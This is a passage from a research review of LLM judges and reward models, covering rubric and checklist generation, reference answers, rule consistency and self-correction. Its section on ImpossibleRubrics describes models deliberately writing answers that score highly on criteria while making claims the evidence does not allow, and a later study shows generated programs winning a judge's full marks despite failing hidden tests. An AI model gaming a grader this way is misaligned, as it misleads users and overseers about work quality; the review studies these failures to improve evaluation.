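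Part of this result follows from how GPT-5 scored the checklists. It gave each one 1 to 5 points for how well it captured the intent of the prompt and separated the better answer from the worse. Checklists with 4 or 5 points counted as good and those with 1 or 2 as bad. To score the separation, GPT-5 had to be told or work out which answer was better, so checklists that favored that answer scored well. A judge that follows such a checklist will tend to pick the right answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that good criteria can be identified in advance. That would require GPT-5 to score the checklists from the prompt alone.

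The experiment does rule out the first explanation, because these judges follow the criteria they receive, even when the criteria lead them to wrong verdicts they would otherwise have avoided.

### Training a judge to reject bad criteria

Kawabata and Sugawara then used this variation in quality for training. They had each untrained model write 16 checklists per training pair, and computed the model's margin with each, which is the log-probability of the right verdict minus that of the wrong one:

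$$m(r) = \log p(l \mid c, r) - \log p(\bar{l} \mid c, r)$$

A checklist counts as helpful if it leads the model to the right verdict and increases the margin in favor of that verdict, compared with using no criteria. It counts as misleading if it leads to the wrong verdict and reduces the right verdict's margin. Suppose the model gives the right verdict a probability of 40% without criteria. A checklist that raises this to 55% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. One that raises it to 48% is neither, because the margin improves but the verdict is still wrong.

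In 16 attempts per pair, Tulu3 wrote at least one checklist of each kind for 4,903 of the 5,000 pairs, and Qwen3 did so for 4,648. So for almost every pair, the untrained model could reach either verdict depending on which of its own checklists it followed.

Direct preference optimisation then trained one copy of the model to write helpful checklists, and GRPO trained another to judge. The judge receives a checklist, labels it helpful or misleading, and then gives a verdict, with separate rewards for a correct label and a correct verdict. After training, whenever it labels a checklist misleading, it judges the pair again without one.

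The table shows average scores over RewardBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench.

| Judge | Tulu3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on verdicts only | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| Same judge with its own model's criteria | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |
| Verdict-only judge with criteria from a 32B model | 70.4 | 78.4 |

C2 beats the ordinary judge by more than three points with both Tulu3 and Qwen3. Learning to reject criteria seems to matter slightly more than learning to write them. On the three benchmarks used for this comparison, replacing the C2 judge with the ordinary one lowered the score by 1.8 points for Tulu3 and 2.3 for Qwen3, while using the untrained criteria writer lowered it by 1.2 and 1.5.

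Some of the gain probably has little to do with criteria. In another test on the 300 pairs, Kawabata and Sugawara gave the judges bad checklists for nine pairs out of ten. The ordinary Qwen3 judge fell to 52%, but the C2 judge still got 70% right, more than the 61% the ordinary judge got with no criteria. Criteria that were mostly bad can hardly have helped the C2 judge, so it must have become better at judging without them. It had also trained on almost three times as many examples, because each pair appeared once without a checklist and usually twice more with one.

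The last row of the table has a similar complication, with criteria from the 32B model raising the Tulu3 judge's score on JudgeBench from 35.8% to 59.2%. Each pair in JudgeBench has one objectively correct answer and one incorrect answer, so the larger model's criteria probably contained parts of the solution.

### How far human criteria are ahead

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares rubrics (lists of criteria) written by models with rubrics written by human experts. Its test set has 1,147 pairs of answers with known labels. For each prompt, experts wrote between two and ten yes/no criteria without seeing the answers. The main comparison uses seven general models as judges, which were prompted to judge but not specially trained for it. The table shows five of them.

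| Judge | No criteria | Own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Replacing a judge's own criteria with human ones added 22 to 28 points for all seven judges. More computation didn't close the gap. Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% however many sets of criteria it wrote, but reached 75.4% with just two human criteria per prompt.

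These gaps were measured on unusually hard cases. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs with complex instructions, pairs in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident, and pairs on which other judges had reasoned badly. Some judges therefore score below 50%. The 32B RM-R1 scored 44.6% overall and 38.9% on chat, where it writes its own criteria.

Zhang and colleagues also found that five methods of generating criteria recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The most successful method starts from general criteria that people wrote. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinated", which seems too harsh, because the experts listed only essential criteria and could have left out sensible ones. But compared with the experts, the models also wrote more criteria that had little to do with the request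 (18% against 10%) and more that were extremely strict.

One of their examples is a request for Java code that converts SQL database queries into MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases", which isn't feasible. Answer A is a partial converter presented as complete. Answer B offers code for a defined subset, with an explanation that full coverage is unrealistic. The human criteria require an answer to acknowledge its limits, so they favor B. The model's criteria require full coverage, along with particular software libraries and a particular design, neither of which the user mentioned. The judge that followed them rejected B as incomplete and accepted A.

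Another user asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human criteria favored the answer that asked for the rate, while the model's criteria favored the one that assumed 3% and calculated correctly.

In both examples the model took the request at face value. A model that doesn't realise a task is impossible can't write a criterion that addresses this, so part of the advantage of human criteria is that experts had already thought the task through. Even with human criteria, judges reach only about 85% accuracy, partly because they sometimes note that an answer fails an essential criterion and pick it anyway.

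### Are a judge's own criteria better than none?

In the RubricBench table, every judge did better with its own criteria than with none. However, without criteria, the judges gave their verdicts with no written reasoning, so the improvement may come from writing out any reasoning rather than from the criteria themselves.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, repeated the comparison on the same pairs and found no overall benefit. Their five judges averaged 57.4% without criteria and 57.3% with criteria they wrote themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained eight points and Qwen3.5-397B lost six. GPT-4o-mini fell from 56.1% without criteria to 51.8% with them. Its score without criteria was 16 points higher than Zhang and colleagues had measured on the same pairs, which suggests that the details of the prompt matter more than most of the effects being studied.

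On RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, where the pairs are less adversarial, self-written criteria lowered scores. The open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% when it judged directly and 78.5% with its own criteria. Sun and colleagues suggest that the criteria replace the judge's overall impression, which was already good, with something no more precise.

All of these are prompted judges. The nearest results for judges trained by reinforcement learning come from C2 and the RM-R1 ablation. In C2, using the judge's own criteria lowered Tulu3's score by 2.2 points and raised Qwen3's by 0.9. In the RM-R1 ablation, asking for criteria added 0.6 points.

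### Learning criteria from preferences

Sun and colleagues argue that self-written criteria fail because they describe good answers in general. Both answers in a close pair are usually clear and complete, for example, so a useful criterion has to distinguish between them. The paper's method, Support Vector Rubrics, therefore learns criteria from about 36,600 HelpSteer3 pairs with known human preferences.

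A language model looks at each pair and proposes criteria that tell the better answer from the worse one. These go into a shared bank, which holds about 1,000 criteria by the end of training. For each criterion $i$, a judge then compares the two answers and produces a number $z_i$ between −1.25 and 1.25. A pass for answer A and a fail for answer B contributes +1, and a preference for A on that criterion adds 0.25. The signs are reversed if B does better. The verdict depends on a weighted sum:

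$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i$$

The weight $w_i$ measures how important the criterion is in general, and $\alpha_i(x)$ measures how relevant it is to prompt $x$. A small network computes $\alpha_i(x)$ from the words of the prompt. If $F$ is positive, A wins.

Training adjusts the weights so that the preferred answers win by a clear margin. After each of the first two rounds, it focuses on the pairs with the smallest or negative margins. A model writes new answers that look plausible but are worse than the preferred one, and proposes criteria that would catch them. In use, the method picks the six criteria with the highest combined weight for the prompt, without using the answers. It is named after support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends only on the cases closest to it.

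With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this reached 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% for the human criteria and 59.0% for the judge's own. With the same bank and no retraining, four other judges scored between 77% and 82%.

The weights matter more than any other part of the method. When Sun and colleagues kept the same six criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%, only about five points above the judge's own criteria. For example, suppose A includes a necessary safety warning and B doesn't, while B is better on two points of style. With combined weights of 0.6 for safety and 0.1 for each point of style, $F$ is 0.6 × 1.25 − 2 × 0.1 × 1.25 = +0.5, so A wins, but with equal weights B wins by two criteria to one. The choice of criteria also matters, but less: replacing the contrastive question with the usual "what makes a good response" lowered accuracy by 9.3 points. The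 ablations don't test learned weights on criteria that the judge writes anew for each prompt.

There are two reasons for caution about the near-tie with human criteria. First, RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, the source of the training data. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with the tests, but the method may still have learned the particular preferences of the HelpSteer3 annotators. Second, the method averaged 87.2% on the three more general benchmarks, practically the same as the judge's 87.0% with no criteria.

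The learned and human criteria also succeed on different pairs. On 27% of the pairs, only one of the two sets led to the right verdict. In one such pair, the user had asked for a polished version of a personal statement. The learned criteria led the judge to prefer a tidy list of suggestions over the rewritten statement, because none of them covered whether the answer did what the user asked.

### Rewarding a model for useful criteria

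Support Vector Rubrics selects criteria from a fixed bank. DeepSeek-GRM and Rubric-ARM instead use reinforcement learning to improve how a model writes new ones.

DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu and others introduced in 2025, writes principles for each prompt, then uses them to critique and score each answer. It earns a reward when the scores put the best answer first. As with RM-R1, an imitation stage comes before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues quote results for the 27B model of 84.5% on RewardBench and 67.0% on RMB after imitation, and 86.0% and 69.0% after reinforcement learning. But the reward covers the principles, critiques and scores together, so these gains of 1.5 and 2 points could come from better critiques without better principles.

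*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which uses two copies of Qwen3-8B. One copy receives only the prompt and writes the criteria, and the other uses them to judge the answers. After an imitation stage, the two are trained in alternation. First, the judge is trained to reach correct verdicts with the writer's criteria while the writer stays fixed. Then the judge stays fixed, and the writer receives a reward of 1 whenever its criteria lead the judge to the correct verdict.

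This is the most direct way to train for useful criteria. The system averages 74.8 over a range of benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for Rubric-RM, a similar pair of models trained only by imitation, and 58.9 for two untrained copies of Qwen3-8B.

Training the writer before the judge lowered the average to 72.4, presumably because the writer then learned from the verdicts of a weaker judge. The judge also earns a reward for going through every criterion and explaining its assessment. Without this reward, the average was 72.6. Combining five verdicts by majority vote removes most of that loss (76.2 with the reward and 75.5 without).

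Neither ablation shows how much training the writer with reinforcement learning contributes. Measuring that would require a run that trains only the judge this way and leaves the writer as it was after imitation learning. Without such a run, the whole gain over Rubric-RM could come from the judge. C2 includes a similar comparison, in which the trained writer added 1.2 to 1.5 points, but its writer learned from preferences between checklists.

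The best outside evidence on Rubric-ARM's criteria comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that the criteria lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on RubricBench. The judge scored 52.0% with them, 55.2% without criteria and 59.0% with criteria it wrote itself. The model that writes Rubric-ARM's criteria had learned what helps one particular 8B judge, which may not help a stronger one. On the safety pairs, GPT-OSS-120B got 25% right with Rubric-ARM's criteria and 60% with none. There are only about 80 such pairs, but the difference is too large to be chance. The criteria may mostly reward helpfulness, which would explain the drop because the better answer to a dangerous request is often a refusal.

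### Criteria that reward unjustified answers

When criteria determine the reward, training reinforces any answer that satisfies them, even a bad one. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how easy it is to find bad answers that satisfy the criteria. Each of its 169 tasks pairs a question with a few documents that can't settle it, so an honest answer has to explain what is missing.

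One question demands a single percentage, with no hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence on hospital patients. The criteria Claude Sonnet wrote for this task gave "0.0%" full marks on one item, on the grounds that no trials had been done. This confuses missing evidence with evidence of no effect. An answer that gave 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained why no probability could be derived scored 36.

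The test used four models. One wrote criteria, a second wrote an answer to score as highly as possible on them, and a third scored this answer and a prepared honest one. A fourth checked the second model's answer against a list of claims that the evidence does and doesn't allow. The criteria counted as exploited if that answer made claims the evidence doesn't allow but scored at least as well as the honest one. Over 150 tasks, between 8% and 26% of the criteria were exploited, depending on which of eleven models had written them. On 45 especially hard tasks, the lowest rate was 36%, while criteria based on the list of permitted claims were never exploited.

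Qin and colleagues found that a general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. The rate on the difficult tasks fell from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, although the drop for Opus 5 could be due to chance. The models apparently need to recognise the particular trap in each task, as with the SQL request.

The percentages are uncertain because they depend on which model does the final check. Qin and colleagues took 45 sets of criteria with their answers and scores, and changed only that model. The exploitation rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two models also flagged all 15 answers that Opus flagged, so even the lowest rate probably reflects a real problem. The rates also describe answers written to exploit the criteria, not ordinary answers, so they are more relevant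 to training, where the pressure to score well is constant, than to a one-off comparison of two models.

### From criteria to verdict

A judge with sound criteria still has to apply each one and combine the results. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that judges apply a rule differently depending on what surrounds it. Six judges checked 500 conversations for violations of 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Each judge checked the rules one at a time and also all at once.

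In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant says it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule to check, but found no violations when it was given all 57 rules together.

Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the full set, nearly always a lower one. Many of the largest changes were in style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational", which resemble the criteria that judges write for themselves. But judges also found fewer violations of some rules that are binding under the Model Spec, such as staying within an agreed scope of action.

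When the judges had to list a finding for every rule before giving an overall verdict, the verdict almost always matched the findings. But the findings differed from those the same judge made when it checked one rule at a time.

Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent on a conversation if its verdict on the whole set differs from the one its separate checks imply, where a single violation is enough to break the set. The inconsistency rate rose from 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of this increase would occur even if the judge were right about the full set. Suppose it wrongly flags a rule in 2% of separate checks, independently each time. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 4% with two rules, but with 57 it is

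$$1 - 0.98^{57} \approx 68\%$$

A correct overall verdict of "no violation" would count as inconsistent in all those cases. The study measures whether a judge's verdicts agree with each other and has no independent labels to show which verdict is right. Judges usually write 4 to 15 criteria of their own, so the figures for small sets are more relevant here.

One possible remedy is to make the judge go through the rules one by one. Compared with simpler prompts, this made three of the six judges more consistent and two less consistent. Lee (2026) likewise reports that reasoning before the verdict makes judgments more accurate but not always more stable, based on *MCJudgeBench*, which tests judges on instructions with several constraints.

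Training worked better, though Liao and colleagues tried it on only two models. They trained Gemma-4-31B with GRPO, rewarding it when its verdict on the whole set matched the one implied by its original separate checks. On new conversations, the inconsistency rate fell from 71% to 38%. The trained judge changed 36% of its overall verdicts but only 4% of its findings on individual rules, and it wrote longer traces that covered each rule in more depth. Because the reward treats the separate checks as correct, the judge also learns any false alarms they contain.

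## Does solving the problem first help a judge or mislead it?

A judge that solves the problem first compares the candidates with its own answer and picks the one that agrees. RM-R1's prompt requires this for reasoning tasks, and J1's suggests it where helpful. A correct answer lets the judge spot a wrong candidate, however well written, but a wrong answer can count against the correct candidate. Experiments have found both effects, though only in prompted judges.

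### The arithmetic of a shared mistake

Take an invented example. A judge compares two solutions to a mathematical problem, one right and one wrong. With probability $p$ it solves the problem correctly and picks the right candidate. When it fails, its answer matches the wrong candidate's with probability $m$, and it picks that one. Otherwise its answer matches neither, and it guesses. Its accuracy is

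$$p + (1-p)\,\frac{1-m}{2}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $m = 0.4$, this is 0.79. With $p = 0.4$ and $m = 0.8$, it is 0.46, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The same formula can be written as

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - (1-p)\,m}{2}$$

so the judge beats chance only if it finds the right answer more often than it makes the candidate's mistake. In the second case it finds the right answer 40% of the time and makes the same mistake 48% of the time. If none of its mistakes matched the candidate's, the same weak solver would judge 70% of pairs correctly. The main danger is therefore errors that judge and candidate share. These are likely when both models learned from similar data, or when a problem has one especially tempting wrong answer.

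A pointwise judge that accepts only answers matching its own will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake, which has probability $(1-p)m$, and reject a right one whenever it fails to solve the problem, which has probability $1-p$. With $p = 0.7$ and $m = 0.4$, it accepts 12% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) proves a more general limit on accepting wrong answers: a judge that reaches its answer independently of the candidate can't accept them more often than it makes mistakes itself.

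Judges usually err in the other direction, by accepting wrong solutions. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, such errors made up 60–65% of the three best judges' mistakes. Solving the problem first can reduce these errors but increase false rejections, which matter when the judge supplies rewards. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) looked at answers about capital cities that one judge rejected and another accepted. Models trained against the first judge more often refused to give these answers, by 11 percentage points for a Qwen model and 17 for a Llama model, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

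### The missing counts for trained judges

Measuring how much solving the problem first affects judges trained by reinforcement learning would require knowing how often they write a reference answer, how often it is right, and how often a wrong verdict follows from a wrong reference. No published figures were found for any of these. The closest result is from an ablation in RM-R1, where performance on reasoning tasks rose by about two points when the prompt also sorted tasks by type. That change probably introduced the instruction to solve reasoning tasks, but the figures cover only the verdicts, not the reference answers.

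The counts would be easy to get. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) trains a judge of mathematical solutions that writes a critique, outputs "correct" or "incorrect", and is rewarded only for the verdict. A program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one. The same program could check any final answer the judge works out in its critique.

The training data may also hide the problem. Each of J1's MATH pairs needs a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem, and JudgeRLVR favored problems that models solve on some attempts but not others. Problems that models get wrong on every attempt, where shared errors are most likely, are therefore rare or absent. A judge could learn from such data to trust its own answer, and only after training meet problems where doing so leads it to a wrong verdict.

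### The judge's own answers against human ones

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test on prompted judges. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each question. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

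Five of the six models then acted as judges and had to pick the correct answer from a pair. They did this with no reference answer, with one they had written themselves, and with the human one. The table shows how well they agreed with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It separates the questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

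| Judge | Solved: none | Solved: own | Solved: human | Failed: none | Failed: own | Failed: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

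The results match the pattern the formula predicts. On questions the judge could solve, its own reference answer raised agreement for all five judges. On questions it had failed, its own reference answer lowered agreement for four judges and made no difference for Phi 4. Some individual differences are within the margin of error, but the direction is consistent.

With human references, GPT-4o's agreement on the failed questions rose from 0.30 to 0.83, so it could compare the answers well enough once it had a correct key. This makes it unlikely that agreement was low mainly because these questions are harder to judge.

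Whether a judge should write its own reference depends on how often it answers the questions correctly. GPT-4o answered about 70% correctly, so its gain of 0.08 on those questions and its loss of 0.14 on the rest roughly cancel out. By the same rough calculation, only Phi 4 clearly gains overall.

The losses may be somewhat exaggerated because some pairs include the judge's own answer. When the judge failed the question, its answer is the wrong one in the pair, and a reference answer from the same model will tend to match it, which pushes $m$ towards 1. A judge should share fewer mistakes with other models, but developers often use a model to judge its own answers or those of a closely related model.

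When the same judges marked single answers instead of pairs, human references still helped every judge, but the judges' own references had no consistent effect. For example, GPT-4o's agreement on solved questions rose from 0.46 to 0.52 with its own references, while Llama's fell from 0.61 to 0.54.

Human references are better mostly because they are correct. Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, as verified by people, and gave the judges its answers as references. Average agreement was 0.61, compared with 0.69 with human references and 0.46 with no reference. It was 0.21 when the human references had been edited to contain an error. So a person can check a model's answer instead of writing one, but the check is necessary. GPT-4 wrote the 40 reference answers supplied with MT-Bench, and 15 of them were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

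### Solving before or after seeing the candidate

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested judges' own reference answers on a larger scale. Eleven prompted judges, from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.1 405B, marked answers by three weaker models as correct or incorrect, one at a time. The questions came from seven datasets, including MMLU Pro (a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

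The standard prompt already told the judge to solve the question step by step before comparing, but the judges' verdicts depended surprisingly little on what they knew. All eleven judges overestimated the share of correct MMLU Pro answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60% at recognizing wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly itself.

In the new method, the judge first answers the question in a separate run, without seeing the candidate, and then receives this answer as a reference. The experiment tests whether this reference helps beyond an instruction to solve the question during the judgment, so it doesn't compare solving with not solving.

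Lin and colleagues measured how closely answering a question correctly correlates with judging an answer to it correctly, after allowing for whether the judged answer was right. On MMLU Pro, the correlation was between 0.13 and 0.29 with the standard prompt and between 0.41 and 0.59 with the separate answer, so the verdicts followed the judge's own knowledge much more closely. A judge that knows little will therefore carry more of its mistakes into its verdicts. On MMLU Pro, the separate answer beat the standard prompt only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions themselves, and Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ on other datasets. They mention the risk that a judge rejects a correct answer because it differs from its own wrong one, but don't count how often this happened.

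Zhou's results suggest that a judge asked to solve a problem with a candidate answer in view often doesn't solve it independently. Under that instruction, a prompted judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers to GSM8K problems, compared with 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. The judge's own error rate on these problems was about 7%, so independent mistakes could explain accepting at most about 7% of the wrong answers. Under the first instruction, either the judge didn't solve the problems or its solutions followed the candidate's.

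The figures also allow a rough estimate of $m$. If the judge fails on 7% of the problems and accepts 1.2% of wrong answers, about one in six of its mistakes matches the candidate's. Matches should be rarer on numerical problems than on multiple-choice questions, because numerical problems have many possible wrong answers.

This matters for J1 and RM-R1 because both have the two candidates in the prompt before they start writing. J1's trace about the sums of subsets solves the problem before discussing the candidates, but that order doesn't make the solution independent of them. The candidates may influence a pairwise judge less than the single answer influenced the judge in Zhou's experiment, because the two candidates disagree and the judge can't follow both. A simple test would be to have a trained judge solve the same problems with and without the candidates, and count how often its answer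 changes to match one of them.

### Committing to a wrong answer

A judge's independent answer is still limited by the judge's own ability. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) shows this with small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run, in 12 rounds of eight, and the two best-scoring programs from each round served as examples for the next. Half the score came from tests the search could use and half from a prompted judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests then checked whether the programs worked.

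One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. With an ordinary judging prompt, 90 of the 96 programs in one run and 93 in the other scored highly but failed the hidden tests. A typical program merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which don't touch. The judge found the line responsible, described correctly what it did and gave it as a reason for full marks. When the judge first had to write its own program and compare the candidates with it, no program in either run scored highly and failed the tests.

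On another task, parsing durations written as text, the same change increased failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program accepted malformed durations, so the judge rewarded candidates that did the same. In one run, the final programs and the judge's program both scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, but the evaluation gave the final programs 0.99.

Opus 4.8's success on the intervals task was partly luck. When Gozel asked it to solve that task three more times, it succeeded only once, so it could easily have committed to a faulty program there too. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the task all three times, and as a judge with the ordinary prompt it accepted only 4 faulty programs out of 96. Two informative tasks with two runs each are too few to estimate how often solving first misleads a judge, but the results do show that a model's general strength doesn't reliably predict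 whether it will. Gozel suggests having the judge solve a sample of the tasks beforehand and checking its answers, which cost about 15 pence for Opus.

### When a reference contradicts the judge

A supplied reference could protect against the judge's own errors, provided the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do so in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with wrong ones. They told thirteen prompted judges to grade short factual answers by the reference. If the reference named the wrong person, an answer naming that person should have been graded correct and the true answer incorrect.

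The table gives the results for SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. The last two columns show how often the judge graded as instructed.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, wrong reference | Accepts answer that matches wrong reference | Rejects true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
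| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 18.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |

GPT-4o rejected most answers that matched the wrong reference, even though its task was only to compare the two. In one example, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the answer were "Bing Russell". GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the enemy is Shere Khan. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the judge had instructions to follow the reference, but ignoring an absurd reference is sensible if the aim is to find true answers.

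The versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering, the closest models here to trained judges, followed the wrong reference far more often. The small one also accepted the true answer three times out of four, so it often approved two contradictory answers to the same question. Prompting a model to reason was less helpful. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, the gap between its accuracy with original references and with wrong ones grew from 49 to 66 points on these questions. The gap shrank from 22 to 18 points when the wrong reference was plausible.

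These results seem to conflict with *No Free Labels*, where human references helped judges on questions they had answered incorrectly. The difference probably depends on how confident the judge was in its own answer. The finance references were correct and fully explained, and the questions were difficult. The wrong references often contradicted facts that most models have learned well, and judges were more likely to follow them when they were plausible or the fact changes quickly.

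Lee and colleagues also took questions on which the judge's answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the reference instead. The gap in accuracy almost disappeared. So judges resist a wrong reference when it contradicts their own answer, but this doesn't protect against their own mistakes, because they apply their own wrong answer about as reliably as a correct one.

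### Tasks with more than one good answer

All of this assumes that an answer either matches the reference or doesn't, which causes trouble even with factual questions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared the verdicts of reference-based judges with human labels on 624 answers. The judges wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the list of references was incomplete. So a match with a trusted reference is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch may only mean that the reference is incomplete.

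Feng and colleagues' grader accepts an answer that matches the reference and otherwise checks it against facts retrieved from Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so the candidate answer can't influence what it finds. On new answers, its average error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders. A reference that a judge wrote itself needs more caution than the one Feng and colleagues used, because the judge and the candidate may have made the same mistake.

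There are many good ways to write a birthday speech or give advice, so a judge that rewards similarity to its own answer marks candidates down for taking a different approach. Gozel left subjective tasks out of the comparison of judging prompts because committing to an answer in advance has no clear meaning there. Lin and colleagues included writing and role-play, but in their tests the judge checked another model's choice between two answers, and the "reference" was the judge's own earlier choice. The correlation of up to 0.93 on writing therefore shows that the judges were consistent with their earlier choices, but not that those choices were good.

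A reference can still be useful for the parts of an open-ended task that have a definite answer, such as the dates in a biography or the constraints in a request. Even then, the judge has to decide which details matter. In EvalPlanner's trace about The Phoenix, the judge faulted both candidates for leaving out "French", a debatable detail from its own reference. This did no harm because it applied to both candidates, but if only one had included the word, that difference could have decided the verdict.

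On open-ended tasks, a judge and a candidate can share tastes as well as errors. A judge's reference has the structure, length and tone its model tends to produce, and candidates from the same model will resemble it. Krumdick and colleagues found a related bias even on questions with definite answers: judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, and the difference was especially large when they had no reference or had written it themselves. A human reference reduced the difference.

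## Do judges catch and correct their own mistakes while reasoning?

Papers on LLM judges use "self-correction" for three different things. Suppose a judge compares two solutions to an equation whose right answer is 4. It may recheck candidate A's working and find a lost minus sign. It may solve the equation itself, get 6, and then find its mistake. Or it may write that A looks better and later choose B. Only the second and third are self-correction, because the first is ordinary judging and the mistake is the candidate's.

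A judge that catches a mistake in its reasoning doesn't always reverse its verdict. It may correct the mistake before it has favoured either answer, or notice it and keep the verdict anyway. *AhaPro* (2026), a study of mid-trace realisations in rebus puzzles, describes a similar trace, in which the model reaches a better line of reasoning and then loses it.

### What to count

To tell whether reversals help, we would need to know how often the final verdict differs from the provisional one, and how many of those changes go from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. The table shows three hypothetical judges, each with 1,000 pairs and 700 correct provisional verdicts.

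| Judge | Reversals | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Correct final verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 15 | 5 | 710 |
| Y | 200 | 100 | 100 | 700 |
| Z | 200 | 60 | 140 | 620 |

Judge Y changes its verdict in a fifth of its traces, but its accuracy doesn't improve, even though it reverses 33% of its wrong verdicts and only 14% of its right ones. Judge Z reverses 20% of each and loses eight points of accuracy. The more accurate the provisional verdicts, the more selective a judge has to be for its reversals to help. At 70% accuracy, it must be more than 2.3 times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one, and at 90%, more than nine times.

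Many traces never state a provisional verdict, so one could stop the trace at several points and make the judge decide at once. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) similarly cut traces on mathematical problems right after a candidate answer and had the model finish. The model gave a different answer in fewer than 0.5% of cases, so the method works well in mathematics.

Using another model to identify revisions is riskier. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou et al., 2026) compared how people and two LLMs labeled 60 sentences written by a language model for mathematics before and after reinforcement learning. Based on the human labels, the estimated share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One LLM's labels closely matched the human results, but based on the other's, the estimate fell from 26.0% to 12.9%.

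### Longer traces and a built-in second look

Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 re-evaluates answers, but they don't count reversals. Chen and colleagues don't count them for RM-R1 either, though they did test longer reasoning. They trained the same 14B model five times, with limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and tested each version with the limit it had in training. Average accuracy over three benchmarks rose with the limit.

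Longer traces could produce this result by letting the judge correct itself, but also by letting it solve a hard problem once or compare the answers in more detail. Each length limit also has its own trained model, so the versions may differ in more than how long they reason. Stopping a single trained judge at different points would separate these explanations better.

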